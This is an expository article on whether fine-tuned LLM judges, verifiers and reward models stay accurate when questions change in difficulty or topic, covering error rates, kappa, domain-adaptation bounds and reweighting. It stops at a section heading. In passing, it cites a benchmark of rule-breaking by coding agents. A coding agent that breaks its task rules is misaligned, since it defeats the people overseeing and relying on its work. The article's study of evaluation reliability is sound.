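# How well learned evaluators of LLM answers generalise to new questions

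## What a learned answer evaluator is and how its questions can change

A learned answer evaluator is a model trained or tuned on labelled examples to judge answers to questions. The answers usually come from a large language model (LLM), and the evaluator is usually an LLM too. It returns a verdict (correct or incorrect), a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers normally check an evaluator on questions like those they tuned it on. They then use it on other questions, which may be harder or about different subjects, and it can be less accurate on these. Generalisation is a trained model's ability to handle cases absent from its training data.

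### Why people use evaluators

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of evaluators, which are grading models on benchmarks, supplying the reward signal when developers train a model by reinforcement learning, and picking the best of several candidate answers when a model is in use. Human graders could do all of this, but they would cost too much at the scale involved.

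Simple matching rules take little compute, but they fail easily. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers that rule-based graders can treat as different, such as "alpha" and "α", "1000" and "10³", and "one hundred" and "100". Long answers are even harder to grade this way, because a model may write several intermediate results or revise its answer before giving a final one.

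### How developers make one

Building a learned evaluator takes four steps: collect questions, collect answers to them, label the answers, and tune a model on the labelled answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, with 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, with 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Several LLMs each wrote 20 answers to every question. The researchers marked each answer against the known one, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect answer from the same LLM, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising a model's style. GPT-4o wrote sample judgements of these pairs, with explanations, which the researchers used to tune three smaller models. One training method taught the judge to imitate the sound judgements, another taught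 it to prefer sound judgements to faulty ones, and a third combined the two.

This procedure also filters the questions. Each pair needs one right and one wrong answer, so a question is dropped for any LLM that answers it correctly all 20 times or incorrectly all 20 times. This removes hard questions for weak models and easy ones for strong models. On DeepScaleR, 36% of the problems remained for Gemma-2-9B, the weakest model, and 65% for Mistral-Small-24B. The judge therefore learns mostly from questions of middling difficulty for the models that wrote the answers, a different mix from the original dataset.

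When simple matching can't determine the label, people or other models have to supply it. Chen and colleagues gathered 191,600 answers from 19 LLMs to 24 question sets and selected about 37,000 of them for training. GPT-4o labelled each selected answer twice. Human annotators checked all of the test data, but in the training data they checked only the harder mathematics problems and the answers on which GPT-4o's two labels disagreed.

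### The forms an evaluator takes

One school science question can illustrate all the forms. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) give the example in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, a competition for programs that grade students' short answers. A pupil must explain how to separate salt from water. The reference answer (the known correct one) is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt." The pupil writes "The water dried up and left the salt." Suppose a second pupil writes that the salt stayed behind in a paper filter, which is wrong because dissolved salt passes through.

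| Evaluator | What it receives | What a good one returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | The question and both pupils' answers | The "dried up" answer is better |
| Verifier with a reference answer | The question, one pupil's answer, the reference answer | "Dried up": correct. "Filter": incorrect |
| Verifier without a reference answer | The question and one pupil's answer | The same verdicts, with nothing to compare against |
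| Reward model | The question and one pupil's answer | A number, say 2.0 for "dried up" and 0.5 for "filter" |

A judge, in this usage, is an evaluator that is itself a language model and writes out its verdict or score. Singh and colleagues describe the pairwise kind as a mapping

$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \rightarrow (C, \hat{V}),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two answers, $C$ is an optional written explanation and $\hat{V}$ is the verdict.

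A verifier returns correct or incorrect for a single answer. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the version with a reference answer as a function of the question, the response and the reference that returns 1 if the response agrees with the reference and 0 if not. The developer can give it the whole response or only the extracted final answer. Much of its job is deciding whether two expressions mean the same thing, whereas a verifier without a reference needs knowledge of the subject or has to work the problem out. Xu and colleagues chose not to let their evaluators write their own reference answers, partly because a wrong reference can badly distort the verdict.

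A reward model returns a number, and its developers train it so that better answers score higher. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies to pairs of answers that people have ranked. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B to the same question, the predicted probability that A is the preferred answer is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

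Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of about 82%. So do scores of 102.0 and 100.5, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a score on its own is not a probability that the answer is correct. A developer who wants a yes-or-no verdict must choose a cut-off, and training does not guarantee that a cut-off suited to one set of questions will suit another.

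The forms overlap in practice. Xu and colleagues trained one family of models on 2.5 million examples to compare answers in pairs, do both sorts of verification, rate answers on a scale, and mark errors in individual steps of a solution.

### Two things that can shift: the questions and the answers

Singh and colleagues split the input of a pairwise judge into two parts. They write the distribution of inputs as

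$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}.$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the question distribution, the mix of subjects, difficulty and formats from which the questions come. $\mathcal{R}$ is the answer distribution, which appears twice because the judge compares two answers. It covers the style of the answers, the mistakes that models of a given ability make, and the quirks of particular model families. Either distribution can change without the other. When a company releases a stronger LLM and people ask it the same questions, $\mathcal{R}$ shifts but $\mathcal{Q}$ does not. When an examiner sets a new kind of question for the same LLM, $\mathcal{Q}$ shifts.

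The multiplication sign is a simplification, because answers depend on the questions. Gemma-2-9B got about 17% of its attempts right on DeepScaleR and about 40% on MMLU-Pro. Moving a verifier from one dataset to the other therefore changes the proportion of wrong answers as well as the questions, even though the same model wrote all the answers. Using pairs of one right and one wrong answer keeps that proportion the same, but the kinds of mistake can still differ.

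The reliability of the labels can also change, but this notation has no symbol for it because the correct verdict is taken as given. That is reasonable for numerical answers but less so for open-ended university-level work, for which Li and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92 between their expert annotators. If people agree less on the new questions, an evaluator can appear to get worse partly because the labels are less reliable.

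A question is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the tuning questions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from one that differs in difficulty, topic or both. An evaluator's generalisation gap is its ID score minus its OOD score on the same measure.

### Difficulty and topic

A topic shift is a change in what the questions are about, such as from school algebra to school history. A difficulty shift is a change in how hard they are to answer, such as from school algebra to olympiad algebra. Real changes often combine the two. For example, Li and colleagues take their questions from university courses and academic competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. For a verifier tuned on school mathematics, most of these questions would be both harder and on a new subject.

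Topic is easy to label, at least roughly. Difficulty is not. Some measures rest on human judgement or on the look of the problem: the school grade at which pupils meet it, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps, the length of the answer. Others use results, most simply the share of people or models who answer correctly. That share depends on who took the test, and item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to correct for this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that test-taker $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

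$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is ability and $\beta_i$ is difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher it is 73%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted this model to the results of thousands of LLMs on six benchmarks, including 5,870 LLMs on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They then compared the model's difficulty estimates with the human-based measures and found mostly weak correlations. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on the competition problems in the MATH dataset. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated fairly well with difficulty on GSM8K (0.49) but not on MATH (−0.08).

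*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) also found low correlations among measures of difficulty, although model accuracy fell as questions got harder on each measure. "Harder questions" can therefore mean different questions in different experiments, and the paper recommends using more than one measure. All these measures concern how hard a question is to answer, which can differ from how hard its answers are to grade. A one-number answer to an olympiad problem may be trivial to check against a reference, while a pupil's rambling explanation of evaporation may be hard to grade.

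### Three degrees of novelty

"New questions" can mean three situations, and Dzikovska and colleagues built a separate test set for each. Their larger collection contained about 10,000 student answers to 197 questions in 15 areas of science.

- New answers to a seen question. The tuning data contain the question with other answers. Another pupil replies to the salt question.
- An unseen question of the same kind. The tuning data lack this question but cover its subject at its level. A pupil explains how to separate sand from water.
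- A question of another kind. Nothing in the tuning data comes from its subject, or from its level of difficulty. A pupil explains why a food chain needs plants. To test for new subjects, Dzikovska and colleagues held back three of the 15 areas completely.

A question is out-of-distribution only if it differs in kind from those the evaluator was trained on. An unseen question of the same kind is still in-distribution, and it is easy to mistake a test on such questions for a test of out-of-distribution generalisation. Singh and colleagues compared judges' performance on new answers to seen questions with their performance on answers to unseen questions from the same source. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen questions, but the experiment did not test a change of subject or level.

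The way the data are split can hide the distinction. If a developer randomly divides labelled answers, rather than questions, into training and test sets, answers to the same question can end up in both sets, and the test then measures little more than performance on seen questions. A test set can also change more than the questions. The "generalization set" of Chen and colleagues uses seven question sets that are not in the training data, but some of its answers also come from four LLMs that wrote none of the training answers, so a drop in performance could come from the new questions or the new LLMs.

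### The basic scores

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. For a pairwise judge it has a weakness, since many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Researchers therefore often present each pair in both orders and count a success only if the judge picks the better answer both times. This is consistent accuracy:

$$\text{consistent accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly in both orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

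Coin-flipping scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on consistent accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero on consistent accuracy.

A verifier can go wrong by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting an incorrect one, and accuracy lumps these errors together. Let TP (true positives) be the correct answers it accepts, FN (false negatives) the correct answers it rejects, TN (true negatives) the incorrect answers it rejects, and FP (false positives) the incorrect answers it accepts. Then

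$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FN + TN + FP}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN},$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}.$$

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer. Its sensitivity is perfect, its specificity is zero, and every model it grades scores 100%.

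Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

A change in the mix of answers affects these scores differently. For example, a verifier with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the values Lee and colleagues use in an illustration, might grade 100 answers to easy questions and 100 answers to hard ones.

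| | Easy questions: 80 of 100 answers correct | Hard questions: 20 of 100 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 78 | 42 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 74% |
| Precision | 92% | 43% |
| Kappa (against the true labels) | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The verifier recognises correct answers at the same rate in both columns, and the same is true of incorrect answers. Its accuracy still falls by 12 points, and more than half of the answers it accepts on the hard questions are wrong.

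Kappa is the usual score for comparing an evaluator with people, because the same formula applies to two human raters. The kappa between human raters on a set of questions is the human agreement level, which can be compared with the evaluator's own kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, compares LLM judges against a kappa of 0.801 between its human annotators. Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. The difference grows when one label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, some violations hardly ever occur, so a judge and a human who both nearly always answer "no violation" agree on almost every case. Chance agreement is then close to 1, and a few disagreements over the rare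 violations are enough to push kappa to zero or below.

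## Why an evaluator can lose accuracy on new questions

Let $x$ be the whole input to a verifier and $y$ the label of the answer, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Tuning fits the verifier to inputs and labels from one distribution. If those it is used on come from a different distribution, statisticians call the change a distribution shift. There are several kinds of shift, and they affect an evaluator in different ways.

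### Three kinds of shift

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) classifies distribution shifts by which probability changes. For an evaluator, $p(x)$ is how common an input is, $p(y)$ is the overall share of correct and incorrect answers, and $p(y \mid x)$, the labelling rule, is the probability that a given answer to a given question gets a given label.

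| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | History questions replace algebra questions, under the same marking rules |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$, in the pure case | The examiner stops accepting rounded answers |
| Shift in the share of correct answers | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | The same kinds of right and wrong answers arrive in other proportions |

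When people ask whether an evaluator will work on new questions, they are usually asking about covariate shift. The standard of correctness stays the same, but the evaluator was not trained on inputs like the new ones.

Under concept shift, the same answer to the same question gets a different label. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a student who writes 1 + 3.14 where the reference answer is 1 + π, which is wrong in an exact calculation but can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. Whether this is concept shift depends on whether the verifier receives the marking instructions. If it does, the two cases are different inputs, and a good verifier could label both correctly. If the examiner never writes the instructions down, the inputs can be identical, and no verifier can then label both correctly.

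Less reliable human labels on the new questions can lower measured accuracy in much the same way as a less accurate evaluator. If annotators mislabel one in ten answers to those questions at random, even a flawless evaluator scores only 90% against their labels.

A shift in the share of correct answers can lower accuracy on its own, as the last example in the previous section showed. It also distorts the scores an evaluator gives the models it grades. In practice, this shift is rarely the only change, since hard questions also change what right and wrong answers look like, which may change the evaluator's error rates.

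### A fall in accuracy with unchanged error rates

Suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 grades 1,000 answers to easy questions, 80% of them correct, and 1,000 answers to hard questions, 30% of them correct. The last column shows the results if its specificity on the hard set also drops to 0.70.

| | Easy set | Hard set, same error rates | Hard set, specificity 0.70 |
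|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 760 of 800 | 285 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 40 of 200 | 140 of 700 | 210 of 700 |
| Verifier's accuracy | 92% | 84.5% | 77.5% |
| Share of answers it reports as correct | 80% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| True share correct | 80% | 30% | 30% |

On the easy set the verifier reports exactly the true figure. This is luck: it wrongly rejects 40 answers and wrongly accepts 40, so the errors cancel. Lee and colleagues give the general formula. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the expected reported share is

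$$q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta),$$

and it equals $\theta$ only at

$$\theta = \frac{1 - q_0}{2 - q_0 - q_1}.$$

Here the reported score matches the model's true accuracy when that accuracy is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. The verifier overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. A developer who checked only the easy set could conclude that the reported scores need no adjustment.

On the hard set, the verifier's errors no longer cancel out, because there are far more wrong answers to accept by mistake. Even with unchanged error rates, its accuracy falls by 7.5 points and the score it reports is 12.5 points too high. The drop in specificity lowers accuracy by another 7 points. The total generalisation gap is therefore 14.5 points, about half from the changed mix of answers and half from the verifier becoming worse at rejecting wrong answers. The graded model's true score falls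 by 50 points between the two sets, but its reported score falls by only 37.5 points with unchanged error rates, or 30.5 with the lower specificity.

Known error rates would let the developer correct the reported score, but only if they still hold on the new questions, and there is evidence that they often don't. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 LLMs as verifiers without reference answers. Sensitivity fell steadily as problems got harder, while specificity showed no clear trend and depended more on which model had written the answers. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. These verifiers weren't tuned for judging, so the pattern may not carry over exactly to ones that are. Still, the results suggest that a fall in specificity like the one in the table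 is more likely when a stronger model writes the answers than when the questions alone get harder.

If sensitivity fell to 0.85 instead and specificity stayed at 0.80, the verifier's estimate on the hard set would be 39.5%. That is closer to the true 30% than the original 42.5%, even though the verifier's accuracy has fallen to 81.5%, so a more accurate estimate doesn't prove that an evaluator is better.

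### A bound on the error

How much can an evaluator lose when the questions change? The best-known theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the distribution behind the training data the source and the new distribution the target. For any classifier $h$, which here is a verifier,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda.$$

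The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of wrong verdicts on questions like those used for tuning, and developers measure it routinely. The target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of wrong verdicts on the new questions.

The middle term measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that verifiers in a class $\mathcal{H}$ can detect. The class might be, for example, every verifier that one could make by changing the weights of a particular LLM. Any two verifiers in the class disagree with each other at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair in the class. Calculating it requires no labels. Differences between the distributions that affect no verifier in the class don't increase the divergence. If the only change were the colour of the paper the questions were printed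 on, and no verifier in the class responded to colour, the divergence would be zero.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best joint classifier, meaning the smallest sum of source and target error that a single verifier in the class can achieve. Concept shift raises $\lambda$ because no verifier can satisfy two conflicting standards. Random labelling mistakes raise it too. If one in ten labels on the new questions is wrong in this way, $\lambda$ is at least 0.10.

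The proof compares $h$ with the best joint verifier, $h^*$. $h$ can be wrong on a new question only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new questions exceeds their rate on the old ones by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on an old question only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

The bound is rarely tight enough to be useful for an evaluator. A large LLM can easily distinguish olympiad problems from school word problems, so the class almost certainly contains two verifiers that agree on nearly every school problem and disagree on nearly every olympiad problem. This puts half the divergence close to 1. With the 8% source error from the example above, the bound limits the target error to about 108% plus $\lambda$. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so the bound holds but doesn't rule out any target error.

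The bound is also hard to apply in practice. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels for the new questions, and someone with enough of these would hardly need the bound, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. Computing the exact divergence is intractable even for simple linear classifiers, so the researchers tried an approximation on Amazon reviews. Their classifiers had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the target was clothing reviews. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate expected from guessing. The ranking of the distances was more useful than their values, since classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing.

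Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a tighter bound by considering only the classifier being used. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier as much as possible on the old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. They then add the difference between the two disagreement rates to the classifier's error on the old inputs. This requires unlabelled examples of the new inputs and assumes that the true labels would not produce a larger difference than the critic does. In tests on 11 image datasets, excluding models trained to hide the difference between old and new data, the bound held for about 99% of the shifts and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four methods that estimate the error directly were off by 7 to 11 points on average,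 but they underestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases. Marchant (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, later proved that the usual ways of training the critic can fail to find the greatest possible disagreement, which would make the bound too low, and proposed a training loss that corrects this.

Any such method has to assume something about how the old and new questions are related. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses a simple example to show that covariate shift alone is too weak an assumption. Evenly spaced points lie on a line, with odd-numbered points labelled 0 and even-numbered points labelled 1. The source contains only the odd points and the target only the even ones. The labelling rule is the same for both, and because the points alternate, a classifier that splits the line at a single place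 can barely separate the two sets. Yet a classifier trained on the odd points is wrong on nearly all the even ones. The paper also proves that, without target labels, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed in general given only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small $\lambda$. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough. A developer can check the divergence, at least roughly, without new labels, but has to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

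### Importance weighting, and what happens without hard questions

If the tuning data contain the right kinds of question in the wrong proportions, there is a standard remedy. Importance weighting multiplies each tuning example's contribution to the training loss by

$$w(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x, y)}{p_{\text{tuning}}(x, y)},$$

the ratio of how common it is in use to how common it is in the tuning data. Suppose a developer has 800 easy examples and 200 hard ones, and expects 20% easy and 80% hard questions in use. Each easy example gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each hard one gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted data then behave on average like 200 easy examples and 800 hard ones. The price is noise, because most of the result now rests on 200 examples.

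If the tuning data hold no hard questions at all, the weight for a hard question would be 0.8 / 0, and in any case there is no example to multiply. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted loss then always falls short of the true loss, since it leaves out everything that goes wrong on the missing questions. The figures from the earlier example show by how much. The verifier is wrong on 8% of easy inputs and, with its error rates unchanged, on 15.5% of hard ones. In a mix of 20% easy and 80% hard its true error is

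$$0.2 \times 0.08 + 0.8 \times 0.155 = 14\%.$$

The weighted estimate contains only the first product, 1.6%. Rescaling the weights so that they average 1 gives 8%, which is the error rate on easy questions. Weighting doesn't improve training either, because giving every easy example the same smaller weight leaves the best-fitting verifier unchanged. A developer could give extra weight to the hardest of the easy questions, but that helps only if they resemble the missing questions in the ways that affect the verifier's errors. Fang and colleagues repair the method by adding labelled examples from the missing region to the tuning data, which requires someone to find and label some hard questions.

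Weighting can also increase error when the tuning data do include the right region. *Impossibility Theorems* describes two problems that differ only in the labels of the target data. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero in one problem, but raises it from zero towards 100% in the other. The learner has no access to the target labels, so it cannot determine which problem it is facing.

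### Where the new errors come from

An evaluator tuned only on easy questions judges hard ones using what it learned from the easy ones. Three mechanisms can make those judgments less accurate.

**Shortcuts.** Tuning favours any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to correctness. Suppose that in a set of school word problems, the correct answers are short and tidy while most of the wrong ones ramble. "Accept short, tidy answers" would then give nearly the same verdicts as "accept correct answers", and may be easier to learn. But a correct solution to an olympiad problem can run to two pages, and a verifier that had learned the shortcut would reject it. Testing on unseen questions from the original source would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. The problem can occur even when $\lambda$ is small. A verifier that is accurate on both sets may well exist,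 but it would score about the same as the shortcut on the tuning data, so tuning could select either. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) concluded that reward models had learned features that usually accompany following an instruction, rather than whether the answer followed it.

A shortcut can also fail on a new population of answers. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A verifier that relies on visible errors will catch the first kind of mistake but miss the second. Singh and colleagues pair answers from the same LLM, which removes some of these clues but can't remove all of them.

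**Missing knowledge.** The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested had no reference to consult, so they often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one under review. When their own answer was wrong, they rejected correct work. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, so they are a major cause, but most of these rejections had other causes.

A simplified model shows why this would hurt sensitivity much more than specificity. Suppose a verifier solves a fraction $s$ of the questions and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Suppose also that when it fails on a question, there is a probability $c$ that it has made the same mistake as a given wrong answer. Then

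$$\text{sensitivity} = s, \qquad \text{specificity} = 1 - c(1 - s).$$

With $c$ = 0.1, a fall in $s$ from 0.9 to 0.4 cuts sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.40 but specificity only from 0.99 to 0.94. The verifier still rejects most wrong answers, though often for a bad reason. Real verifiers also follow the steps of the answer, so their sensitivity should fall less sharply. Specificity would fall more where $c$ is high, as it might be for multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option.

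An evaluator can sometimes check an answer without being able to solve the problem. For example, it can check the proposed prime factors of a large number by multiplying them together, which is much easier than finding them. Missing knowledge does the most harm when there is no such easy check. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on hard mathematics problems, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at around 0.65, even for verifiers that were much better at solving problems.

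**Unfamiliar forms of answer.** A verifier tuned on whole-number answers may later have to compare intervals, chemical formulas, physical quantities with units or answers in several parts. Even if the questions are no harder and the verifier handles the subject well, it may not treat 0.5 km and 500 m as equal, or it may compare only the first part of a three-part answer. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that some errors are of this kind. They collected a verifier's recurring mistakes and, where a fixed rule could correct them, wrote the rule as code that ran before the model. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 91.29% to 93.05%. The underlying LLM and its knowledge of the subjects were unchanged, so the gain must have come from better comparison of answers.

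### What a reference answer changes

A verifier with a reference answer mostly compares two answers, and that comparison need not get harder when the question does. In the bound, $\lambda$ stays small because one comparison rule can work for both easy and hard questions. The pairs of answers may also look similar across the two sets even when the questions do not. When questions get harder, a verifier with references should therefore lose less accuracy than one without, provided the form of the answers stays familiar.

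A study of medical questions offers some support for this. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) used gpt-5-mini to judge answers to questions about medical images, with the correct answer supplied. On 200 free-form answers, gpt-5-mini agreed with a human annotator 96.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.930. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and had no medical expertise, and no clinician reviewed the labels, which makes them weaker as a check on the medicine. But the annotator could still match answers to the reference without specialist knowledge, and the LLM gave nearly the same verdicts. The paper didn't test judging without the correct answer, so the result doesn't show how much the reference helped.

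The separation no longer holds when a question has several valid answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines an answer as correct if it belongs to the set of correct solutions, but a single reference gives only one member of that set. For example, a model asked for a prime number between 20 and 30 may answer 29 when the reference is 23. The verifier must then check whether 29 is prime. For a harder question, this check requires the knowledge that the reference was meant to replace.

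A verifier can also misjudge how much numerical error is acceptable. A physics student who takes gravity as 10 m/s² instead of 9.8 will get an answer about 2% away from the reference in many problems. The reference doesn't include a tolerance, and the convention may differ between a school exam and an engineering one. A verifier that learned one convention will apply it to questions where the other holds, which is another case of concept shift.

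References can also be incomplete, especially for explanations. The reference answer to the salt question in the previous section is only that the water evaporated and left the salt. Suppose one pupil adds that cooling the vapour would give the water back, and another that the salt evaporates too if the pan gets hot enough to boil the water. The reference covers neither addition, so the verifier needs some chemistry to accept the first and reject the second. Proofs are an extreme case, because a valid proof may share almost no steps with the reference, and checking it can take as much skill as answering the question.

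## How in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores are compared

Suppose an evaluator is right 91% of the time on unseen questions similar to those it was tuned on, and 76% of the time on a new set of questions. The raw generalisation gap is 15 points, but poor generalisation may not explain all of it. The new set may be harder to judge, even for an evaluator tuned on it. It may also contain a different share of correct answers, or more labelling errors.

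Two scores are not enough to tell these causes apart, so the table lists five, with invented figures. "Source" means the evaluator's original tuning questions and "target" means the new ones. The letters $S$, $T$ and $Z$ stand for accuracies, as in Clymer and colleagues.

| Score | Evaluator | Test questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ | Tuned on source questions | Source | 91% |
| $S$ | Tuned on source questions | Target | 76% |
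| $T$ | Tuned on target questions | Target | 84% |
| $Z_I$ | Untuned | Source | 78% |
| $Z$ | Untuned | Target | 70% |

The raw gap is $I - S$. Putting $T$ between the two scores splits it into two parts:

$$I - S = (I - T) + (T - S).$$

In this example, 7 points of the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores remain when each set has an evaluator tuned for it. The other 8 points are lost because the evaluator was tuned on a different set of questions from the one it was tested on.

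Label mistakes alone can produce a sizeable raw gap. If a verifier's true accuracy is $a$ and a random fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e.$$

The last term accounts for wrong verdicts that count as right because the label is also wrong. If true accuracy is 91%, a 10% label error rate lowers measured accuracy to 82.8%. Label quality can vary a lot between datasets. An undergraduate checked samples from seven of Clymer and colleagues' datasets and agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time on one that asks which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes. A low score on that dataset is weak evidence against a reward model, because it may not be possible to do much better.

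### A different mix of easy and hard questions

One way to account for difficulty is to sort both sets into groups and compare like with like. Suppose the evaluator above is right on 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones. The source set is 80% easy and 20% hard, which gives

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 75\% = 91\%.$$

The target set is 30% easy and 70% hard. If the evaluator is exactly as good within each group as before, its accuracy will be

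$$0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 75\% = 81\%.$$

The change in mix therefore explains 10 of the 15 points. Only the remaining 5, from 81% down to the observed 76%, need another explanation. In general, if $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of group $k$ in the source and target sets, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the evaluator's accuracies in that group, then

$$I - S = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,a_k + \sum_k q_k\,(a_k - b_k).$$

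The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the loss within groups. A within-group loss of 5 points could mean that accuracy fell to 90% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, or that it stayed at 95% on easy questions and fell to about 68% on hard ones. The developer has to check the group scores on the target set to find out which.

This loss is smaller than the 8 points of $T - S$ because reweighting compares the evaluator with its own performance on the hard source questions, while $T$ comes from an evaluator trained on the target questions. That second evaluator may do better on hard questions than the original did.

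Reweighting needs enough hard questions in the source test set. With 100 source questions, only 20 are hard, and the 75% figure has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of nearly 10 points. That alone makes the predicted 81% uncertain by about 7 points. Each group must also contain comparable questions in both sets. If "hard" covers school competition problems in one set and olympiad problems in the other, the extra difficulty is counted in the within-group loss and looks like a failure to generalise.

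In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) measured how scores change on new test sets, including text from new sources. They tested models that answer questions, not evaluators. The models had been trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage. The researchers built new test sets from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, using nearly the same procedure as SQuAD's makers. They scored over 100 models by F1, which measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and the known one. Compared with the original test, scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon.

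The researchers then sorted the questions by type of answer, such as people, places and numbers, and reweighted each model's SQuAD scores to match the new mix. For Reddit, this predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points, but the actual drop was 14.0. Grouping by the difference in sentence structure between question and answer predicted a drop of 1.9 points, and grouping by the kind of reasoning required predicted almost no drop. So the models did worse on Reddit questions than on SQuAD questions of the same type. Difficulty could still be a cause, because the Reddit questions may be harder in some way that none of these groupings captures.

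### People as a yardstick

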